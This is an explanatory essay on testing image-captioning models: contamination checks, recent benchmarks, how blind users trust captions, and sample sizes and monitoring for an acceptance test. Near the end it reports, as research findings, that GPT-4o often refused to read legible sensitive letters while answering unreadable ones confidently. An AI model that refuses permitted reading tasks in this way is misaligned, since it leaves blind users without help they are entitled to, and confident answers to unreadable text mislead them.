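Testers don't know exactly what the training data covers, so they have to use images that are likely to fall outside it or look for signs that the model was trained on the test data.

**Images made after the training cutoff.** A photograph taken after a company finished collecting data cannot be in the training set, so the model cannot have memorised its caption. But a new photograph of a dog on a beach still resembles many older ones. An upload date after the announced cutoff also doesn't prove that the model has never seen an image, because people repost old pictures and companies may update a model after that cutoff.

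New images may also be harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet set was. To allow for this, a tester can use an older model that finished training before either set appeared as a control. Suppose a new model's captions are acceptable for 85 percent of the old public images and 75 percent of the new ones, while the older model gets 60 and 56 percent. The older model scores 4 points lower on the new images, so about 6 points of the new model's 10-point drop may come from having seen the old test. This assumes that the change in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

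**Private images.** Photographs that nobody has published also rule out memorised answers, as long as they stay private. But they need not be unusual, since one family's holiday pictures look much like another's. They also tend to come from few people. If ten households contribute 40 photographs each, pictures from the same home share rooms, cameras and objects. With a correlation of 0.1 between failures within a household, the 400 photographs are worth only

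$$\frac{400}{1 + 39 \times 0.1} \approx 82$$

independent ones. One photograph from each of 100 households would give a more precise result.

**Rare domains.** Thermal images, microscope slides and technical drawings are less common on the web than photographs of pets, so they are more likely to be unfamiliar to a model. But the company that trained it may have licensed a large collection of them. These images may also be hard for anyone to caption, and grading the captions may take an expert. A low score on microscope slides shows that the model is unsuitable for them, but it can indicate a problem with unfamiliar images only if people who know the field do much better. Even then, the model may have scored low because the task needs special knowledge.

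If the training data are public, a tester can check for contamination by searching them for copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this using CLIP's vectors and found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1 percent of the test sketches. Test images from the same dataset as the training images can be duplicated too. ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 2.7 percent of its validation images.

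A few copies of test images in the training data may raise the score only slightly. If a share $c$ of the test images are in the training data and the model does better on them by $g$ points, the overall score rises by $c \times g$ points. CLIP was right for up to 69 percent of the sketches with copies in LAION and 35 percent of those with no close match. Even this 34-point difference, on 3.1 percent of the images, adds only about 1 point. If a company has trained on the whole test, $c$ is 1 and the score rises by the full $g$ points.

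A tester can check a closed model for contamination by showing it a test image with the first half of a reference caption and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. An exact completion is strong evidence of contamination if the caption is long and oddly phrased. It is weaker evidence for a caption like "A man riding a wave on a surfboard", which a model might well produce without having seen it. The tester can also change a detail in the image, such as the colour of a car, and see whether the model still gives the original colour.

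Some methods instead compare the model's confidence on test images with its confidence on images that it can't have seen. If the two sets also differ in age or style, the method may detect that difference rather than prior exposure to the test images. None of these checks can prove that a model hasn't seen the test images, because it can benefit from an image without being able to repeat its caption. They also look for particular images, while the CLIP results suggest that models benefit more from seeing other pictures in the same style.

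### OODBench

*OODBench*, from February 2026, uses a different substitute. It selects objects that models probably haven't learned to connect with the picture, because the objects have little to do with the scene or look unusual. The images come from COCO and three other public collections, two of them made for self-driving cars.

CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, score how well the name of each object fits the image. An object counts as out-of-distribution for a scoring model if its score is very low or if the name of something else scores higher. Objects flagged by both models form the hard set, and those flagged by only one form the easier set. The benchmark's roughly 40,000 questions ask whether the image contains the object and, separately, whether it does not.

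| Model | Ordinary items | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both | Drop from ordinary to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 26.8 |
| Gemini (version not given) | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 26.5 |
| InternVL2.5, 8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 21.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 21.6 |

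Guessing would give 50 percent, so the models do poorly on the hard items. But those items may not be out-of-distribution. The benchmark selects objects that two models have trouble with, and a tiny spoon at the edge of a photograph is hard for any model to recognize, however many spoons were in its training data. COCO's images are also among the most likely to be in a model's training data.

Selecting items by low scores also picks up labelling mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of the object labels are wrong, and the scoring models flag 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. Wrong labels then make up 14 percent of the flagged items, and a perfect model would lose points on all of them. Lin and colleagues checked samples by hand, which should reduce the problem. Testing people on the same questions would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty and bad labels, but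 the main results compare the models only with guessing.

The wording of the prompt also changed the results. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, Gemini's accuracy on the hard items rose from 63.5 to 73.5 percent, while GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary items fell from 92.0 to 78.1 percent. A tester who compares models with a single prompt may therefore be measuring how well the prompt suits each model.

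*OODBench* is good evidence that multimodal models from about 2024 often missed objects that didn't fit the scene. It can't show whether later models, which are very different, also miss them.

### PerceptionRubrics

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, tested 25 models, including several from 2026, on 1,038 images full of detail. Each image has a list of about ten facts to check. About four are essential, and the others are details that models often get wrong. Another language model reads the caption and decides which facts it gets right. If $G$ is 1 when the caption gets every essential fact right and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is 1 for each of the $k$ other details that it gets right, the score is

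$$S = G \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

One essential mistake therefore reduces the score for that image to zero. The table gives average scores in percent for some models in the June 2026 results.

| Model | Natural scenes | Documents | Screens | Charts and tables | Science | Puzzles | Art and culture | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 79 | 74 | 59 | 73 | 81 | 61 | 73 | 70.1 |
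| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79 | 72 | 54 | 76 | 86 | 64 | 72 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 69 | 60 | 55 | 64 | 78 | 58 | 57 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 55 | 63 | 71 | 68 | 59 | 48 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 43 | 60 | 65 | 62 | 52 | 44 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59 | 46 | 48 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 49 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 37 | 14 | 14 | 19 | 20 | 9 | 13 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 24 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 12.6 |

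A model can get more than half of the facts right and still score about as low as GPT-4o's 12.6. If it gets each of four essential facts right 70 percent of the time, independently, it gets all four right for $0.7^4 = 24$ percent of images. If it also gets 55 percent of the other details right, it scores 13. With 95 percent on the essential facts and 86 percent on the other details, it scores 70. The strict scoring magnifies the progress since 2024, but that progress is still very large.

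In CapArena, GPT-4o's descriptions of everyday photographs did about as well as careful human ones, but here it scores 24 on natural scenes. The images here are denser, and a description can win a comparison in CapArena despite an error that would score zero here. People might also score badly here, because the references average 770 words and few people would write that much unprompted. Without a human score, we can't assume that a score of 79 on natural scenes is 21 points below human level.

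GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 wrote the reference descriptions and revised each other's. Wei and colleagues discarded every image on which the three did not agree, and people checked the rest. This saved a great deal of work, but it probably removed many of the images that are hard for the best models. An error that all three made would enter the reference unless the human checkers noticed it. Models related to these three may also have an advantage. Seed and Gemini models take the top four places, though GPT-5.5 does not do especially well.

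Scores on the seven domains are useful for choosing a model but do not measure distribution shift. The images come from existing public benchmarks, any of which may be in the training data, and a crowded screenshot may be harder to describe than a landscape. Comparing models on the same images is more informative. GPT-5.4 has the highest score of all 25 models on screens but trails Qwen3.5 by 8 points on natural scenes, so the better choice depends on the images.

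### A test with human-written references

*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses long descriptions of 300 images written by people instead of model-written references. It breaks each description into a checklist of facts, and a language model marks each fact as right, wrong or missing in a caption. Coverage is the share of facts that a caption mentions, rightly or wrongly, and precision is the share of those that it gets right. Multiplying the two gives the approximate share of all facts that a captioner got right.

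| Open-weight captioner | Coverage | Precision | Facts right | Facts wrong | Facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 68.5 | 86.1 | 59% | 10% | 32% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62.0 | 85.4 | 53% | 9% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 48.6 | 77.7 | 38% | 11% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5, 1B | 48.3 | 65.2 | 31% | 17% | 52% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 8B | 41.2 | 50.4 | 21% | 20% | 59% |

Captions from the two InternVL models contain about the same number of details, but the small model gets many more of them wrong. A single score would not show whether a captioner leaves things out or makes mistakes, and a blind user may mind a mistake much more than an omission.

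Precision, however, covers only facts on the checklist, so adding an imaginary dog doesn't lower a captioner's precision unless the dog contradicts a checklist item. A tester who cares about invented objects still needs to count them separately, as with CHAIR. The results from August 2026 also show that proprietary models generally score high on both measures, but like *PerceptionRubrics*, they don't compare familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

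### Weaknesses that remain

A lack of training examples no longer explains some of the mistakes that older captioners made. Web data contain plenty of dolphins, so if a current model mistakes a dolphin's fin for a bird, as the COCO-trained captioner did, the mistake must have another cause. The scores of nearly 80 on detailed natural scenes, under strict marking, also suggest that ordinary photographs from outside COCO are no longer a special problem for the best models.

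Fifteen of the 25 models in *PerceptionRubrics* had their lowest score on screens, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 25 points lower there than on natural scenes. But GPT-5.4 did slightly better on screens than on natural scenes, although the earlier GPT-4o scored 7 on screens and 24 on natural scenes. Multimodal models therefore don't inherently have this weakness, and a user can avoid much of it by choosing a different model.

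Wei and colleagues found that models passed most individual checks but passed all the essential checks for an image much less often. The gap was smaller for stronger models. For a bank statement or a medicine label, where one wrong digit can spoil the whole description, passing every essential check matters more than average accuracy.

It is unknown how well the newest models notice objects that don't fit the scene. *OODBench* reports large drops, but for models that newer ones have far surpassed on other tests, so the newest models would need to be tested on it. A better test would use pairs of images that people describe equally well, such as a fire extinguisher in a corridor and the same extinguisher on a beach, at the same size and just as visible. If a model mentions the extinguisher less often on the beach and people don't, the unusual setting is the likely cause, whatever the model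 was trained on.

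## Deciding whether a captioner is good enough for a given set of images

Someone who wants a captioner for one purpose needs to know how often its captions are good enough on the images it will be used for. A tester can measure this without knowing whether those images are out-of-distribution for the captioner, even if the training data are secret. For example, before an organisation releases an app that describes blind people's phone photographs to them, it can run an acceptance test. People grade the captions for a random sample of users' photographs, and the app passes only if the results meet limits that the organisation set in advance.

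### Choosing the photographs

The best source of test images is a trial in which blind volunteers use the app for a few weeks and agree to let the organisation keep their photographs. The test images should be a random sample of everything they submit, including the failures. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), which introduced the collection behind VizWiz-Captions, lists blur, poor lighting and fingers over the lens among the problems that blind photographers can't check for. Gurari and colleagues report that 9 percent of the photographs in VizWiz-Captions were judged too poor to caption by most of the five workers. The test should include such pictures because the app should respond to them by asking for another photograph.

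VizWiz-Captions cannot fully replace a trial because its makers left out pictures with private content. *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (2023) notes that this included people's faces. Users do photograph such content. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. Of the 551 recorded uses, 16.5 percent involved sensitive content such as prescriptions, tax documents or faces.

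Six of the 20 people accounted for about half of those uses. A random sample of photographs therefore gives more weight to heavy users, while a sample of one photograph per person counts everyone equally. The organisation should decide which it wants, and recruit many volunteers either way, because one person's photographs resemble each other.

If users can ask questions about a photograph, the test should cover the answers too. Gurari and colleagues compared 24,842 questions from VizWiz users with the human-written captions for the same photographs. The exact answer appeared in at least one of the five captions for only 33 percent of the questions. When they checked a smaller sample by hand, which also catches reworded answers, they found the answer in the captions for 23 to 38 percent of the questions, depending on the type of question.

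### How well blind users notice wrong captions

The volunteers can't see when a caption is wrong, so asking whether they were satisfied would be simpler but isn't a reliable test. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues showed six blind people 14 tweets with captions from a Microsoft service. They warned the participants that some captions would be wrong, and four were completely wrong.

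Participants still tended to believe the captions, and made up explanations when one didn't fit the tweet. In one example, Hillary Clinton had tweeted that the country's best days were not behind it, with a photograph of herself walking onto a stage. The caption described a man doing a trick on a skateboard. One participant suggested that the man might be older, which would fit the message, and said she would probably have shared the tweet as a picture of a skateboarder. She had also said she always checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them.

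MacLeod and colleagues then tested different warnings on 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some read how likely each caption was to be right, and others how likely it was to be wrong. The second wording lowered trust in captions that didn't fit the tweet, from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, and didn't change trust in captions that did. The effect is small, and the warnings are useful only if the confidence scores are accurate. The service assigned 98 percent confidence to "a horse standing on top of a lush green field" for a picture of an alligator on a golf course.

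Multimodal models make fewer mistakes, but users still have trouble finding the ones that remain. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. Participants found an average of 0.53 claims when they had one description per image, and 2.62 when they had a summary of where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability was also lower with the summary, at 3.93 out of 7 compared with 5.78.

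With the summary, 91 of the 104 claims that participants called false or speculative really were, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. But they found nearly all of these claims by noticing disagreements between models, so this method misses any mistake that all the models make. The participants were also looking for errors, which people seldom do when they use captions for everyday tasks.

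In everyday use, participants in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. The researchers checked its output against the photographs:

| What the app produced | Share with false content |
|---|---|
| First description, one sentence long | 8.2% |
| Answers to all answerable questions | 22.2% |
| Answers that required reading text or graphics | 34.6% |

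The false answers included wrong cooking times and wrong doses of medicine. The app told one participant that a piece of cheese had no blue mould on it, and he learned otherwise only because a friend was nearby. Users mostly gave low trust ratings in cases like this, when they could check the answer at once. Newer models read documents much better than GPT-4o, so a 2026 app probably makes fewer errors, but the problem with users' ratings remains. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) still describes blind users as unable to confirm a description's accuracy themselves.

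### The rating scale and the limits

The graders therefore need to see the photographs. They should also know what the user wanted to find out, since the caption "a box on a table" may help someone looking for a box but not someone looking for a painkiller.

The four-point scale of Tran and colleagues needs some changes for this use, because its "bad" grade doesn't separate captions that mislead from captions that only miss the point. A possible scale, with examples for a photograph of a medicine box, is:

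| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | all the important details and no errors | the right name, dose and warning |
| Usable | some of the important details and no errors | the right name only |
| Unhelpful | no errors, but not what the user needed | "a box on a table" |
| Minor error | false, but unlikely to do harm | the wrong colour |
| Harmful error | could lead to injury, loss or serious embarrassment | 200 mg instead of 100 mg |

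The first two grades count as satisfactory. An omission can also be a harmful error, for example if the caption names a cleaning product but leaves out a warning that the user asked about. Blind people should help define harm, because they know how they would use the information. Having three graders per caption, as Tran and colleagues did, allows a majority decision, but any caption that even one grader calls harmful is worth checking again.

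The organisation then sets two limits, one for satisfactory captions and one for harmful errors. A harmful error rate of 2 percent means one harmful error every five days for someone who takes ten photographs a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the alternative, which may be a sighted volunteer who also makes mistakes, or no help at all. The organisation should write the limits down before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on the app may find reasons to call 3 percent acceptable, or to regrade a few harmful errors as minor.

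### How many photographs

If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen captions is satisfactory, the 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 70 percent of the captions for 400 photographs are satisfactory, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 65.5 and 74.5 percent. The app passes if the minimum is 65 percent, but the test is inconclusive if the minimum is 70 percent. For a subgroup of 20 photographs with the same result, the margin is 20 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

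Harmful errors are rarer, so it is better to work out how many the test can allow. Suppose the limit is 2 percent. A captioner exactly at the limit would make 8 harmful errors in 400 photographs on average. If the test allows at most three, that captioner has only about a 4 percent chance of passing.

This rule also rejects many good captioners. One with a true harmful-error rate of 1 percent, half the limit, passes only 43 percent of the time. With 1,000 photographs, the organisation can allow 12 harmful errors, and the same captioner passes about 79 percent of the time. A larger test therefore mainly reduces the chance of rejecting a captioner that is good enough.

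Comparing two captioners takes more images than testing one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $d$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, with separate photographs for each captioner, the organisation needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

photographs for each. For $p = 0.7$ and $d = 0.05$, this is about 1,300 each, or 2,600 altogether.

Running both captioners on the same photographs usually takes far fewer. A photograph on which both succeed or both fail gives no information about which is better, and only the share $u$ on which exactly one succeeds adds noise. The number of photographs is then about

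$$n = \frac{7.85\,u}{d^2}$$

If the captioners differ on 20 percent of photographs, about 630 photographs are enough, and the graders assess 1,260 captions instead of 2,600. If they differ on 10 percent, about 310 are enough. Fewer photographs are needed because captioners tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If their failures were independent, $u$ would be 42 percent and the formula would again give about 1,300 photographs, although both captioners could still be tested on the same set.

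### Subgroups

An app can meet both limits on average and fail badly on one kind of photograph. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test of two reading aids, which recognised 100 percent of the words in flat printed material but only 13 percent on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Suppose medicine labels make up 3 percent of an app's photographs, and the harmful error rate is 10 percent on labels and 1 percent on everything else. The overall rate is

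$$0.03 \times 10\% + 0.97 \times 1\% \approx 1.3\%$$

This is below a limit of 2 percent, even though one label in ten has a harmful error. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 12 labels, so the organisation should collect several hundred more and set a separate limit for them. To keep the extra labels from distorting the overall rate, it then weights each group by its share of real use, as in the formula above.

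The VizWiz results show how much image quality can matter and how the metric can mislead. Gurari and colleagues grouped the test photographs by how many of the five workers had judged each one too poor to caption. The table gives scores for AoANet trained on VizWiz-Captions.

| Photographs | CIDEr-D | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| No worker called the photograph too poor | 64.3 | 14.3 |
| One or two did | 56.0 | 14.2 |
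| Three or four did | 44.3 | 10.6 |
| With text | 62.7 | 14.6 |
| Without text | 52.5 | 12.9 |

Some of the decline on poor photographs comes from having fewer reference captions, because workers who rejected a photograph wrote no caption for it. The hardest group has only one or two references per image. The higher score on photographs with text is more surprising, since none of the three captioners was designed to read. Gurari and colleagues suspect that captions for these photographs follow a few patterns that are easy to learn, such as "a box of ... on ...". They also told the workers to summarise text instead of copying it, so a captioner could score well on a photograph of a medicine box without naming the medicine.

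Images can also be grouped by the people in them. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had workers judge the skin colour and gender of 28,315 people in COCO's validation images. Four of the six captioners they tested scored 1.9 to 3.2 CIDEr points higher on images of lighter-skinned people than on images of darker-skinned people. The other two showed no clear difference in CIDEr, and none of the six showed a clear difference in SPICE.

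These gaps are small for captioners that score above 90, and wording may explain part of them. Zhao and colleagues matched images of the two groups for similar scenes, then trained a program to distinguish the groups by which of 100 common words, excluding racial terms, appeared in the human captions. Given one caption from each group, the program matched them to the correct groups about 62 percent of the time. People therefore described similar scenes in somewhat different words, which alone can change CIDEr. The published error ranges also cover only variation between repeated trainings of the same captioner, not variation from the choice of test images.

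A small gap in average scores can also hide the mistakes that matter most. One captioner used a racial or cultural term in 14 captions, and for 10 of those images, no human caption included such a term. It called people "Indian" or "Mexican" when neither word applied. Fourteen captions have almost no effect on an average over thousands of images, so a tester needs to search for such terms directly.

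In the images that Zhao and colleagues labelled, 7.0 percent showed darker-skinned people and 1.4 percent (226 images) showed darker-skinned women. A random sample of 400 photographs with the same proportions would include 28 of darker-skinned people and about 6 of darker-skinned women. Even the result for the 28 would have a margin of error of 17 points. Different people appear in different photographs, so the groups can't be compared on the same images, which would take fewer photographs. Detecting a 5-point gap between two groups therefore takes about 1,300 photographs of each.

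VizWiz-Captions is unsuitable for this comparison because it has no faces. For current models, the comparison should also include refusals. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, GPT-4o usually declined to describe people, but not consistently. One participant got several refusals when asking about gender or eye colour, while two others got descriptions of their own appearance. Like the worst-group scores discussed earlier, the lowest result among many small subgroups is partly due to chance, so the organisation should decide which subgroups matter before the test.

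### Withholding doubtful captions

An app that makes too many harmful errors may become good enough if it withholds the captions most likely to be wrong. It can instead ask for a new photograph, refer the user to a person, or give a vaguer description. The Microsoft service of Tran and colleagues, described earlier, gave a vaguer description whenever its confidence score was below 0.25.

| | COCO | MIT | Instagram |
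|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent or good, all captions shown | 73.4% | 44.9% | 31.5% |
| Excellent or good, doubtful captions replaced | 75.2% | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| Embarrassing, all captions shown | 3.0% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Embarrassing, doubtful captions replaced | 2.3% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

The gain is largest on Instagram, the source on which the captioner did worst. But the confidence model, which decides when to withhold a caption, was trained on roughly 2,450 graded images, including about 950 from Instagram and another 750 from the MIT collection. These came from the same sources as the test images, though the images themselves were different. The gain could be much smaller on a source that is new to the confidence model as well as to the captioner. An organisation that uses a confidence score should test it on photographs from its own users.

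The ratings may also be too high for vague captions. The share of "excellent" captions on Instagram rose from 15.1 to 23.3 percent, although that grade required all the important details and the replacement captions named only one thing. Naming one thing may be enough for some pictures, but a test for blind users should count vague and withheld captions separately.

The confidence score was far from perfect even on familiar sources. On Instagram, "bad" captions had an average confidence of 0.26, just above the threshold, so roughly half of them probably got through. Raising the threshold would withhold more bad captions, but also more good ones. A report should therefore give both the share of photographs that get a caption and the error rate among those captions. Suppose 1,000 captions contain 40 harmful errors, and the 200 captions with the lowest confidence scores contain 24 of them. Withholding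 those 200 lowers the harmful error rate from 4 to 2 percent, but also removes 176 captions without a harmful error. The organisation should choose the threshold on one set of photographs and run the acceptance test on another, since a threshold chosen to pass a particular test will do better on that test than in use.

People differ on whether they would give up some information for greater reliability. One participant interviewed by MacLeod and colleagues wanted less information if it was reliable. Another preferred more, even if some was wrong, so that he could decide for himself whether to trust it. An app could let users choose, but the second participant's approach depends on his being able to tell when to distrust a caption.

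Another approach is to detect unfamiliar images. In *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning*, Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2022) used the probability that a captioner gives to its own caption. They measured how often a COCO image gets a more probable caption than an unfamiliar image does, where guessing would give 50 percent. For six captioners trained on COCO, the overall figure was 82 to 90 percent across eight kinds of unfamiliar image. It was above 90 percent for random noise and cartoon faces, but only 73 to 77 percent for natural scenes with unknown objects, which an app is much more likely to receive.

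A figure of 75 percent is weak for deciding about single images. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 5 percent of the familiar images catches only about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones. The figure also depends on how the captioner picks words. For one captioner, the figure for unknown objects was 74 percent when it kept several of the best unfinished sentences, and 56 percent when it picked each word at random from the ten most probable. An unfamiliar image can still get a good caption, so a tester should check the score against harmful errors as well as against the source of the images.

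For current models, *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to tell right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar images. Measures based on word probabilities averaged about 67 percent on the same kind of scale. Two new measures, which estimate how much the evidence inside the model conflicts or is missing, averaged 89 and 95 percent. These results are promising, but the test used yes/no questions from a single benchmark. The new measures also need access to the model's internal values, so an organisation that pays for a closed model can't compute them.

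Instructing a model not to answer when it is unsure may not work. When Huang and colleagues added "None of the above" to multiple-choice questions and told two models to choose it if unsure, the models chose it less than 5 percent of the time, although about 30 percent of their answers to the original questions were wrong. In the diary study, GPT-4o often refused to read sensitive letters that were legible, yet gave confident answers when the text was unreadable. The acceptance test should therefore include unreadable photographs and count a confident answer to one as an error.

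### Monitoring after release

A passing result applies to the photographs and model tested, and both can change. New users may photograph different things, and the same users' needs vary over the year. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, for example, collected their data from October to December, when some participants were travelling for the holidays. The supplier may also update the model.

Two sets of photographs help to tell these causes apart. The organisation can keep the original 400, caption them again after every update, and compare the old and new captions. It can also have people grade a fresh random sample every month. If the score on the original photographs holds steady while the monthly score falls, the new photographs have probably changed. Mixing a few old captions into each month's batch shows whether the graders have become stricter.

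Monthly results will vary by chance. If the organisation raised an alarm whenever a result fell outside the 95 percent margin, it would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year ($1 - 0.95^{12}$). With a margin of three standard errors, the chance is about 3 percent. For 200 photographs a month and a normal rate of 70 percent, the lower alarm threshold would be about 60 percent. A lasting fall to 65 percent would trigger the alarm in only about one month in twelve, so the organisation should also look at the last six months together. The rate over those 1,200 photographs has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is small enough to reveal the fall. The organisation should check similar photographs immediately after any harmful error.

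Confidence scores can help detect a change in the mix of images even if they are too weak to judge single images, because the app can compute them for every photograph. With the threshold that flags 5 percent of familiar images and about a quarter of unfamiliar ones, the flagged share rises from 5 to about 7 percent if unfamiliar images grow from almost none to 10 percent of the total. With 5,000 photographs a week, the standard error is only 0.3 percentage points, so the rise would be clear within a week. It would not show whether the captions had got worse, but the organisation could have people grade a new sample at once and withhold more captions until the results were in.
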